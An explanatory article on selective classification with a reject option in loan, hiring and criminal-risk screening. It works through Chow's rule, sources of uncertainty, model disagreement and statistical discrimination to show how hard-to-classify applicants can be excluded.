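# How screening systems that act only on confident predictions exclude people who are hard to classify

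## What does it mean for a system to decide only when it is confident?

Lenders, employers and insurers use statistical models to sort applications. Such a model takes what the organisation knows about an applicant and returns a prediction, for instance that the applicant will repay a loan. Some of its predictions are close to certain and others are little better than a coin toss. An organisation can choose to act on the near-certain ones and set the other cases aside. Computer scientists call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. (The "reject" in that phrase refers to a case on which the model gives no prediction. It does not mean a refused applicant, although the two can come to the same thing.)

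Letting a system decide only when it is confident has clear appeal when mistakes are serious and there is a good fallback. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method notes that a wrong medical reading can kill a patient, while a doctor can easily take over an X-ray on which the model gives no answer. The approach is less straightforward in screening people for loans, jobs or insurance. An applicant whose case the organisation sets aside may get a careful second look or may never get the loan, and the mathematics of the method does not determine which.

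### The basic terms

Take an imaginary lender with 1,000 applicants. It uses a classifier, meaning a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "will repay" and "will default". For each applicant $x$ the model produces a probability of repayment, $p(x)$. If $p(x)$ is above one half the prediction is "repay", and otherwise it is "default". The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own preferred answer:

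$$\text{conf}(x) = \max\{p(x),\ 1 - p(x)\}$$

Confidence differs from creditworthiness because it measures how likely a prediction is to be correct, whether that prediction is "repay" or "default". An applicant with a 0.95 probability of repaying gets a "repay" prediction with 95% confidence, and an applicant with a 0.10 probability gets a "default" prediction with 90% confidence. Confidence is lowest for applicants whose probability of repaying is near 0.5.

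The lender now picks a threshold, $\tau$. Where confidence reaches $\tau$, the model gives its prediction. Where confidence falls short, the model abstains, and the cases on which it abstains make up the uncertain region. Two figures then describe the system's performance:

$$\text{coverage} = P(\text{conf}(x) \ge \tau)$$

$$\text{selective accuracy} = P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{conf}(x) \ge \tau)$$

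Coverage is the share of applicants who get a prediction at all. Selective accuracy is the share of correct predictions among those applicants only.

Researchers measure confidence on different scales. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a legal and technical study of abstention in British lending and criminal justice, uses entropy. This measure of doubt runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even chance. With two classes, the choice of scale matters little, because entropy and the probability of the likelier class put applicants in the same order of certainty. For example, the applicants with entropy above about 0.72 bits are those with predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

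A further property, calibration, concerns whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that among all the applicants to whom it gives 0.85, about 85% do repay. Developers rarely check this for a whole population, according to Sargeant and colleagues, let alone within each demographic group. For now, suppose that the lender's model is calibrated and that its applicants fall into six bands:

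| Probability of repaying | Applicants | Prediction | Confidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | repay | 0.95 | 380 |
| 0.85 | 200 | repay | 0.85 | 170 |
| 0.70 | 150 | repay | 0.70 | 105 |
| 0.55 | 100 | repay | 0.55 | 55 |
| 0.30 | 100 | default | 0.70 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 50 | default | 0.90 | 45 |

### The accuracy-coverage curve

If the lender acts on every prediction, coverage is 100% and 825 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, an accuracy of 82.5%. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender no longer acts on the predictions for the 100 applicants at 0.55, so coverage falls to 90% and accuracy on the remaining 900 rises to 85.6%. At 0.8, the model covers 650 applicants and 595 of its predictions are correct, or 91.5%. At 0.9, it covers 450 with an accuracy of 94.4%.

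The accuracy-coverage curve plots these pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective accuracy on the vertical axis. At the right-hand edge, where coverage is complete, the curve is at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and it rises as coverage falls.

The curve rises as long as less confident predictions are wrong more often. Raising the threshold removes the least confident predictions first, and removing predictions that are less accurate than average raises the average accuracy of the rest. No individual prediction improves. The lender's model is right about 595 people at a threshold of 0.8 and about 825 with no threshold. Its accuracy is still higher at 0.8 because the threshold reduces the total number of predictions by a larger proportion than the number of correct ones.

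In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested neural networks on five standard datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell, which is the usual pattern, but accuracy for a particular group can stall or even drop.

The highest possible curve comes from an ideal confidence score, which ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this limit for a classifier whose ordinary accuracy is $a$. Selective accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to $a$, because the system accepts only correct predictions. Beyond that point it can add only errors, so the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is $a/c$. At 90% coverage, the lender could reach at most 0.825/0.9, or 91.7%, but it actually gets 85.6%.

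In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) break this shortfall into its causes. Some of it is irreducible. For the 100 applicants at 0.55, the application form may contain nothing that separates the 55 who will repay from the 45 who will not. Other parts come from a model too simple for the task, too little data, a change in the population since training, or a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order. Recalibrating a model usually does little for its curve because the common methods stretch or squeeze the probabilities without changing their order, so the same people drop out in the same sequence. Recalibration does matter once the lender fixes a threshold such as 0.8, because it changes who falls above or below it.

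### Chow's rule

The curve shows which combinations of accuracy and coverage are available, but not which one the lender should choose. To choose, the lender needs to specify the cost of an abstention. The standard method is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow. The version here follows *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008).

Let a wrong prediction cost 1, a correct one cost nothing, and an abstention cost $d$. For an applicant with probability $p$ of repaying, the lender has three options:

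- Predict "repay". This is wrong with probability $1 - p$, so the expected cost is $1 - p$.
- Predict "default". This is wrong with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $p$.
- Abstain, at a certain cost of $d$.

The cheapest course is to take the smallest of the three. Abstention wins when $d$ is smaller than both $p$ and $1 - p$, which is the same as saying

$$\max\{p,\ 1 - p\} < 1 - d$$

The left-hand side is the model's confidence, so the best threshold is $\tau = 1 - d$. The lender should abstain on everyone for whom the model's confidence is below that threshold.

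Suppose an abstention counts as a fifth of an error, so $d = 0.2$. Then everyone between 0.2 and 0.8 stays undecided, which in the table is 350 people. The lender makes 55 errors on the other 650, and the 350 abstentions count as 70 more, for a total of 125, against 175 if it had predicted for everyone. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the same figure of 0.2 to point out that the rule needs little information. Once an applicant is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability of repayment is 0.88 or 0.96. Poor calibration does harm when it puts applicants on the wrong side of the threshold. If applicants with a stated probability of 0.85 repay only 75% of the time, each prediction about them adds an average of 0.25 errors, and the lender would have done better to abstain.

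As the penalty $d$ for abstaining rises, the uncertain region narrows. At $d = 0.4$, it covers only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. At $d = 0.5$ or more, it vanishes, because guessing the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining can never have a lower expected penalty than guessing.

The rule also works in reverse, which is perhaps more useful for examining an existing system. Bartlett and Wegkamp observe that $d$ can be read as the highest chance of error the operator will tolerate in any single case. A lender that insists on 95% confidence therefore acts as though leaving an applicant undecided is a twentieth as bad as making a mistake, whether or not anyone at the firm has stated that figure.

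Treating both kinds of error as equally costly is a poor simplification in lending, because a bad loan usually costs more than a lost customer. *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (2025) treats the general case with an example from hiring, in which calling back an unsuitable applicant, failing to call back a suitable one and deferring the decision each have their own cost. If a bad loan costs a lender 5, turning away a good customer costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.5, then approval is the cheapest option only when the probability of repayment is above 0.9, and refusal only when it is below 0.5. The uncertain region has moved upward and now holds 450 of the 1,000 applicants, all of whom are more likely to repay than to default.

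### From reading machines to neural networks

The idea began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a reader for worn and blurry type. It had one output channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for doubtful cases. In 1970 Chow worked out the general trade-off between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and asked which combinations of error and coverage (the share of cases a system decides) a learning algorithm can achieve. A system that abstains on everybody makes no errors, so a guarantee about error is useful only with one about coverage. They proved that in some unfavourable settings, a system can guarantee zero error only by abstaining on every case. Geifman and El-Yaniv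 (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to the large neural networks used in modern image recognition.

That 2017 work also let users set the threshold by choosing an acceptable error rate, rather than by estimating how much harm abstaining does. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that in many applications nobody can sensibly estimate that harm, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Their procedure ranks labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold that covers as many cases as it can while keeping the error rate under the target with 99.9% probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it had to label everything. With a target of 1% error, it labelled 78.6% of fresh images with an error rate of 0.92%, and abstained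 on the rest.

The opposite approach is to fix coverage and accept whatever error results. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes these as the two usual formulations of the problem. Fixing coverage is easy in practice. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) rank a held-out sample by confidence and, for a target coverage of $c$, cut off the lowest $1 - c$. A lender with enough staff to review 350 files in every thousand could set its threshold this way. The size of the uncertain region would then depend on the staffing budget, and an applicant's chance of falling in it would depend partly on how confident the model was about other people.

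### What can follow an abstention

An abstention is not yet an outcome for the applicant. Something has to happen next, and for a lender there are roughly four possibilities:

- A person reviews the case. This is the step that most of the technical literature has in mind; Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, speak of deferring the task to a human expert. In consumer credit, Sargeant and colleagues expect such applicants to wait longer and to depend more on which loan officer picks up the file.
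- The lender asks for more evidence, such as payslips or bank statements. The need is familiar in hiring too. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), on automated job interviews, notes that an incomplete answer may support neither a favourable nor an unfavourable judgement of the candidate.
- The lender offers a slower or dearer route, perhaps a smaller loan, a higher rate or a demand for a guarantor.
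- Nobody takes the case up, and the application lapses or the lender refuses it by default.

Chow's rule has one number, $d$, for all of these, and the operator sets it. Bartlett and Wegkamp require $d$ to be known in advance and suggest that, in a medical setting, it reflect the cost of additional tests and perhaps of delayed treatment. Delay affects the patient, so $d$ can include losses to the person being classified as well as the operator's own. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost differ from case to case, writing it as $c(x)$, and a designer could use that freedom to change what the system optimises. But in the standard version the cost is a single constant, and a lender left to itself will naturally set it to what an abstention costs the lender.

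How much an undecided applicant loses depends heavily on what the lender does next. Of the 350 people whom the imaginary lender leaves undecided at $d = 0.2$, the table shows that 190 would repay. If a competent reviewer sees their files within a day or two, most may lose very little. If the lender asks for documents, some lose an evening to paperwork, and anyone who cannot produce them loses the whole loan. If the lender refuses by default, all 190 are excluded from credit although no one has judged them unsuitable. The formula counts a loss of 0.2 for each of them in all three cases. For the applicants, a lender that abstains below 0.8 and then does nothing is no different from one that approves applicants above 0.8 and rejects everyone else.

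## Who ends up in the uncertain region, and why?

At a threshold of 0.8, the imaginary lender made no decision on 350 of its 1,000 applicants. Their probabilities don't show why they were hard to classify. One person at 0.55 may have no borrowing history, while another may have a long history with mixed evidence. The reason matters because a remedy that resolves one case may not help with the other.

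### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a set of benchmark tests for uncertainty estimates, explains that it does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

One way to separate them is to train several models and compare their answers about the same person. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, use a method of this type. Suppose $M$ models give an applicant repayment probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with an average of $\bar{p}$. With two classes, and leaving out a constant factor, the total uncertainty splits like this:

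$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic term grows as the models' predictions spread apart, and the aleatoric term grows as each model's prediction gets closer to 0.5. Suppose ten models all give a baker 0.5. Her total uncertainty is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. For a courier, five models predict 0.9 and five predict 0.1. His total is also 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. Both average 0.5, so a threshold on the average probability treats them alike, although more training data would probably make the courier easier to classify and would not do so for the baker.

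"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person. Data on another ten thousand borrowers would not reduce the uncertainty about the baker, but her shop's order book might. That uncertainty is irreducible only given the facts that the lender records. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, likewise treat noise in an outcome as the effect of unobserved variables.

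### Little information about the applicant

A 22-year-old who has never had a loan or a credit card applies to the lender. She has a thin file, meaning a credit record with too few accounts or too short a history to support a reliable score. Whether the model abstains on her depends on how other people behaved, not just on her thin file.

If the lender has no information that separates one member of a group from another, its model has to give all of them the same score. That score is calibrated only if it equals the share of the group that repays, known as the base rate. With the threshold still at 0.8, if 90% of young people without a credit file repay, each gets 0.9 and the lender approves them all. If 70% repay, each gets 0.7 and the model abstains on everyone, including the 70% who would have repaid. If only 15% repay, the model predicts with 85% confidence that each person will default.

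The model therefore abstains on an empty file only when the base rate is between 20% and 80%, and extra information can move people into or out of the uncertain region. In the 70% group, suppose bank statements show that two thirds of applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 20% chance. The average is still 70%, but the model can now decide about everyone. In the 90% group, suppose the statements show that a fifth of applicants have only a 58% chance of repaying and the rest have a 98% chance. That fifth would have received loans without the statements, but the model now abstains on them.

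The lender also chooses which group to base an applicant's score on. The 22-year-old belongs to several groups, including people her age, people without a credit file and tenants in her town, each with its own base rate. Two lenders that use different groups could give her scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and both could be calibrated.

### Few similar people in the training data

A pharmacist who moved to the country last year has a salary, a lease and a bank account, so the lender knows a fair amount about her, but few past borrowers resemble her. Suppose people like her repay 85% of the time, which is above the model's 80% threshold. If the model estimates that rate from 25 earlier borrowers, there is about a one in six chance that fewer than 80% of them repaid, in which case it will abstain on her. With 2,500 earlier borrowers, this would almost never happen.

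Chen and colleagues call this source of error variance and separate it from two others. For each group $a$, the average error is

$$\text{error}_a = \text{noise}_a + \text{bias}_a + \text{variance}_a$$

Noise is the error that would remain under the best possible rule for the recorded facts. Bias, in the purely statistical sense used here, is the error from using a type of model too rigid to follow the group's pattern. Variance is the error from training on one sample instead of another. Noise is aleatoric, while *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) classifies bias and variance as epistemic.

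To test how much sample size matters, Chen and colleagues used American census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Their model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. The difference between these two rates shrank by 40% when they enlarged the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same type. These figures measure how scarce data worsens predictions, not how many people would fall below a confidence threshold.

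A shortage of data about a group can also perpetuate itself. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) points out that in consumer lending, outcomes are available only for a selected part of the population. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it turns away every newly arrived pharmacist on whom its model abstains, its next training set will contain no more of them than the last.

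### Wrong or contradictory records

A man's credit file might show ten years of punctual payments and a recent default that belongs to a stranger with the same name. Some past borrowers with similarly mixed files repaid and others defaulted, so his predicted probability of default moves towards the middle. But a mistake doesn't always lower the model's confidence. If the stranger's default were the only entry in the file, the model might predict with near certainty that he would default.

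Incomplete records can affect one group more than another. Kuzucu and colleagues studied a dataset of 961 YouTube videos used to train depression-detection systems. The dataset's creators had cut every recording at 596 seconds, which removed more material from women's recordings because they tended to be longer. When the models used sound alone, aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.28 for women and 0.22 for men, and accuracy was 63% for women and 75% for men, although the data included twice as many women. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this to the cutting, which is plausible, but a proper test would require models trained on the uncut recordings. When the models used both sound and picture, the uncertainty gap disappeared but the accuracy gap remained.

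Bad photographs cause similar trouble in remote identity checks, where software compares a selfie with the picture on an identity document. The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested five commercial systems on about 4,000 volunteers. Two worked equally well across age, gender, race and skin tone, while another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that one system failed to verify about half of the people it should have verified, with an overall false negative rate of 53.1% (±8.2 points). A genuine applicant's chance of being verified therefore depended heavily on which vendor an agency had hired.

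An applicant's difficulty might come from an old camera, and GSA planned to examine whether picture quality and phone model affected the results. The published rates count false rejections rather than abstentions, so they do not directly measure an uncertain region.

### Outcomes that are hard to predict from any data

A freelance sound engineer has a complete, accurate file, and the lender has records of thousands of freelancers like her. Whether she can repay depends on how many festivals hire her next summer. If 60% of people with files like hers repay, adding more freelancers to the training data will only make the 60% estimate more precise.

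Noise of this sort varies between groups, and the group with more of it is not always the one you would expect. Using one of several methods, Chen and colleagues estimated that the unavoidable error in the census data was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. They also proved that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error rates for both only if someone measures new variables or makes the predictions less accurate than they could be for at least one group.

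Comparing error rates within groups can show where a new measurement might help. Among people in managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations the gap was much smaller, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could narrow the gap. In a separate test on hospital notes, error rates in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

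### Disagreement between equally accurate models

A lender's model might predict that a plumber will repay his loan, while a second model that is just as accurate overall predicts that he will default. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It can happen because models with the same number of errors can make them about different people. The imaginary lender's model makes 175 errors per 1,000 applicants. A second model with 175 errors would match all of its predictions if both made the same errors, but would differ on 350 applicants if none of the errors overlapped.

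Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure for each person, the conflict ratio. A developer trains many models of similar accuracy and counts how many predict each outcome for person $x$:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_1(x),\ n_0(x)\}}{n_1(x) + n_0(x)}$$

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that when the ratio is high, a medical prediction may depend on something as trivial as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training.

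Conflict and low confidence often occur together, but models can agree on a prediction that none of them is confident in. If every model gives the plumber a 0.55 probability of repaying, they all predict "repay" and his conflict ratio is 0, yet they would all abstain at a threshold of 0.8.

Estimates of how many people are subject to conflict vary widely, depending on how researchers search for conflicting models and how much less accurate than the best model they allow those models to be. A percentage therefore means little without the search method and the accuracy tolerance. Several estimates come from COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants' records used for predicting who will reoffend. With 500 decision trees, Frohnapfel and colleagues found at least one conflicting prediction for 48% of the people in it, and an exhaustive method that produced over two million trees raised this to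 52%. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) allowed models up to one percentage point less accurate than the best. They found conflict in 12% of COMPAS cases with a quick search, and in 50% with a slower one that tried to flip each person's prediction in turn. When they loosened the tolerance from three points to nine on artificial data, the share rose from 28% to 56%.

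The strongest evidence that the problem can be milder comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate alternatives to it and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated near the cutoff between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo required every model to have small error gaps between groups and to treat adverse facts as raising risk, which may have excluded more unusual models. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, but the other 30% or so got at least one conflicting prediction, which is closer to the COMPAS results than the 91% suggests.

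### How uncertainty falls across groups

Sargeant and colleagues describe high uncertainty for under-represented groups as the underlying problem with abstention, but the measured pattern is less clear. Kuzucu and colleagues used the COMPAS data to train a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible values for each internal weight. They drew ten versions of the network for each prediction and averaged the uncertainty within each group.

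| Group | Cases | Accuracy | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 70% | 0.230 |
| White | 2,103 | 68% | 0.158 |
| Under 25 | 1,347 | 64% | 0.346 |
| 25 to 45 | 3,532 | 71% | 0.171 |
| Over 45 | 1,293 | 75% | 0.103 |
| Women | 1,175 | 77% | 0.160 |
| Men | 4,997 | 68% | 0.205 |

A group's size in the training data is a poor guide to how uncertain the predictions about its members will be. Uncertainty was 46% higher for Black defendants than for white ones, although there were more Black defendants in the data and accuracy was about the same. It was also higher for men than for women, although men outnumbered women by four to one. The under-25s had 3.4 times the uncertainty of the over-45s, although the two groups had almost equal numbers of cases.

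A model can also be uncertain about people it classifies accurately. On a small artificial dataset, Kuzucu and colleagues' network was 95% accurate for each of two groups, but its aleatoric uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one of them. Its probabilities for that group were close to one half, so the network was badly underconfident. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have left almost the whole group without a decision, even though nearly all the predictions were correct.

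The evidence on disagreement between models is mixed as well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research in which conflicting predictions fell disproportionately on minority groups. In the Catalan data, Singh and Castillo found that agreement stayed high within each subgroup.

### Who is responsible for the uncertainty

Sargeant and colleagues quote a legal argument that the modeller is responsible for epistemic uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is a true underlying risk. On this view, a lender is responsible for the uncertainty that comes from having too few pharmacists in its data, but not for the uncertainty caused by the festival season.

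Ali and colleagues apply a similar division to fairness corrections. Equalising all errors between groups can mean overturning decisions in clear cases to compensate for unavoidable mistakes. They would equalise errors only where equally accurate models disagree, which they take as the sign of epistemic uncertainty. On artificial data, a standard method that equalised false positives cut accuracy from 89% to 77%, while theirs kept it at 89%. On COMPAS, the standard method lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the practical advantage of their method depends on the data.

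I-beams of law and fairness aside, the division is hard to measure.

On the COMPAS data, Kuzucu and colleagues' epistemic scores were 0.0006 for Black defendants and 0.0004 for white ones, hundreds of times smaller than the aleatoric scores. By that measure, the modeller would be responsible for almost none of the uncertainty. Yet on versions of the same data, wide searches found equally accurate models that disagreed about half of the people. The epistemic scores came from ten draws from one network, which explore far fewer alternatives than a deliberate search does, so how much uncertainty counts as epistemic depends partly on how thoroughly someone looks for it.

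Agreement between models doesn't prove that uncertainty is irreducible either. Ali and colleagues assume that the models are flexible enough for the task, and models that all lack the same fact will tend to agree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* attributes noise to data collection rather than the learning process, and the lender decides what data to collect. If the lender never asks freelancers for their signed contracts, it causes some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty about the sound engineer.

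*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) extends the distinction to discrimination and attributes the aleatoric part to biases in how the data is generated. A modeller may not be able to remove those biases with the data at hand, but the institutions that produced the data might be able to.

### People whom no protected category captures

A person can be hard to classify for several of these reasons at once. A woman who returns to work after six years of caring for a parent has no recent employment record, and few past applicants have a history like hers. Someone who went from the navy to pastry-making to accounting may have a full record that matches nobody else's. A recent migrant may have a long credit history in a country whose records the lender cannot read. Each could be an excellent applicant and still get a predicted probability near the middle of the range.

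The group measurements above provide little information about such people, since they compare groups by race or ethnicity, sex, age and, in Catalonia, nationality. Singh and Castillo mention an outside audit of RisCanvi that found a significant gap in false positive rates between nationals and foreigners, but "foreigner" includes both people who arrived last year and people who have lived in Catalonia for decades. None of these studies reports separate results for returning carers or people with unusual careers, so they don't show how often such applicants' cases end up undecided.

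The conflict ratio avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no group label. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act give their customers a tool to compute it for each individual. An employer could then see that equally good models disagree about a returning carer without knowing that she had been one. Finding out whether carers as a group fare worse would require knowing who the carers are. Employment dates can show a six-year gap, but not whether the person was caring for a parent, ill, studying or in prison.

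## Can uncertain people be excluded by a system that never abstains?

The imaginary lender could stop abstaining and approve everyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8. It would make the same 600 loans as before and refuse the 350 people it used to abstain on.

A plain cutoff like this one ignores confidence, but it can still shut out people the lender knows little about, such as applicants without a credit file who all get the same score of 0.7. Economists developed a theory of this effect in the 1970s while trying to explain differences in pay.

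### Statistical discrimination

The theory is known as statistical discrimination, and one of its founding papers is Phelps (1972), *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*. The version here follows Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. A worker has a true skill $q$, but the employer sees only a test score $y = q + u$, where $u$ is random error. The employer's best guess is

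$$\hat{q} = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, y$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average skill in the worker's group and $\gamma$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in skill. The employer ignores the group average if the test is perfect ($\gamma = 1$) and relies on it entirely if the test is uninformative ($\gamma = 0$).

Suppose two groups have the same average skill, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Workers who score 20 points above average get skill estimates 16 points above it in the first group and 8 points above it in the second. For workers who score 20 points below average, the estimates are 16 and 8 points below it, respectively. Lower reliability therefore hurts strong candidates and helps weak ones. Aigner and Cain pointed out that if pay follows expected skill, these effects cancel and both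 groups earn the same on average. They doubted that such theories explained much of the discrimination in labour markets.

The effects of noise on strong and weak candidates no longer cancel when an employer hires only above a cutoff. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, Black and white workers have identical skills, but the test measures white workers perfectly and Black workers not at all. An employer that accepts only people with above-average expected skill hires half the white workers and no Black workers. The noise harms strong Black candidates without helping weak ones, who also miss the cutoff. Aigner and Cain thought this case fitted college admissions better than the labour market. It also fits a lender that gives a yes or no answer.

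### Why a best estimate stays close to the average

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, applied the idea to algorithmic scores. Let $A$ be an applicant's true ability to repay, on a scale where anyone above 0 would repay. The lender's score $S$ is its best estimate of $A$ from financial data, so

$$A = S + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the data miss. People with a score of 0.5 have an average ability of 0.5, whichever group they belong to, so the lender has no reason to distrust the score.

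The picture changes if we start from a person's ability and ask what score to expect. With normally distributed $S$ and $\varepsilon$, the average score of people with ability $a$ in a group with mean $\mu$ is

$$E[S \mid A=a] = \mu + \frac{\text{Cov}(S,A)}{\text{Var}(A)}\,(a-\mu)$$

Since $S$ and $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated, $\text{Cov}(S,A)$ equals $\text{Var}(S)$. If $\gamma$ now stands for $\text{Var}(S)/\text{Var}(A)$, the share of the variation in ability that the score captures, the formula becomes

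$$E[S \mid A=a] = (1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\, a$$

The expected score lies between the person's ability and the group mean, and it moves towards the mean as the data become less informative. This happens even if the lender never sees which group the person belongs to. Reich assumes that income, debts and assets already account for the average difference between the groups. Reich also found the same pattern in a lending simulation that left education out of the score.

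In Reich's worked case, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the group means are 0 and −1. Two people with ability 1, one from each group, have expected scores of 0.5 and 0. Their actual scores vary around these values. With Reich's variances of 1 for both $S$ and $\varepsilon$, the person from the higher-average group has about a 24% chance of approval at a cutoff of 1, and the other person has about an 8% chance. At a cutoff of −1, their chances are about 98% and 92%.

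Across everyone who would repay, the true positive rates (the shares of suitable applicants whom the lender accepts) are about 29% and 9% at the strict cutoff, and 97% and 88% at the lenient one. Reich proved a theorem about what it takes to close such a gap. If predictions are imperfect and base rates differ, the lower-average group can have a true positive rate at least as high as the other group's only if at least one of these conditions holds:

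- The group makes up a larger share of accepted applicants than of suitable applicants.
- The lender's decisions are more accurate for the group. Its accepted members are at least as likely to repay as those of the other group, and its refused members are more likely to default.

The proof rests on an identity that holds within each group:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted} \times \text{share of those accepted who repay}}{\text{share who would repay}}$$

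Suppose the lender approves 400 people from a group of 1,000 in which 800 would repay, and 300 from a group of 1,000 in which 600 would. If 90% of approved borrowers repay in each group, both true positive rates are 45%. If only 80% of the lower-average group's approved borrowers repay, its rate drops to 40%, and the lender would have to approve about 338 of its members to make the rates equal again. The theorem doesn't require normal distributions. Its conditions are necessary for equal rates, but meeting one doesn't guarantee them.

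### The effect of noise alone

Reich's two groups differ in average ability, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of noise. In an example without this difference, ability has the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. The lender's scores capture 50% of the variance in the well-documented group and 25% in the poorly documented one.

| | Standard deviation | Share above 1 | Share above −1 |
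|---|---|---|---|
| True ability, both groups | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Scores, well-documented group | 0.71 | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Scores, poorly documented group | 0.50 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Scores based on less information cluster more tightly around the average. A cutoff above the average therefore excludes a larger share of the poorly documented group, and a cutoff below it excludes a smaller share. With a cutoff at exactly the average, half of each group passes.

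Poor information harms good applicants mainly when selection is strict. Among people whose true ability is above 1, about a third of the well-documented group pass a cutoff of 1, compared with about one in twelve of the poorly documented group. At the lenient cutoff, the lender bears more of the cost of poor information, because it accepts weak applicants it would have rejected with better records.

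A lender can be strict even if it has no limit on the number of loans it can give. If a bad loan costs 5 and a lost customer costs 1, as before, a lender that can't abstain should approve only people whose chance of repaying is above five in six, or about 0.83.

### Competition for a few places

A shortlist takes people from the top of a ranking until the places run out, so an applicant's chances depend on everyone else's scores. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) describes a hypothetical college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. A model predicts each applicant's probability of being qualified, and staff read the files in order from highest to lowest. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little data on the 2,000 minority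 applicants and gives them all 0.1.

The probabilities are calibrated, and about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified. But about 900 of the 1,000 people at the top are qualified, so the staff fill every place before opening any minority applicant's file. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would not have flagged the minority applicants either, because the model is 90% confident that each of them is unqualified.

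*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a college that admits fewer than half its applicants. The college knows how noisy each group's grades and references are, and it corrects for any average bias in them. A group that is equally skilled but has noisier grades and references still gets less than its share of places. Its highly skilled members are less likely to get in than equally skilled people from the other group, although the gap shrinks towards zero for the most exceptional. The people admitted from this group are also less skilled on average than those admitted from the other, because the college misses many of the group's best applicants.

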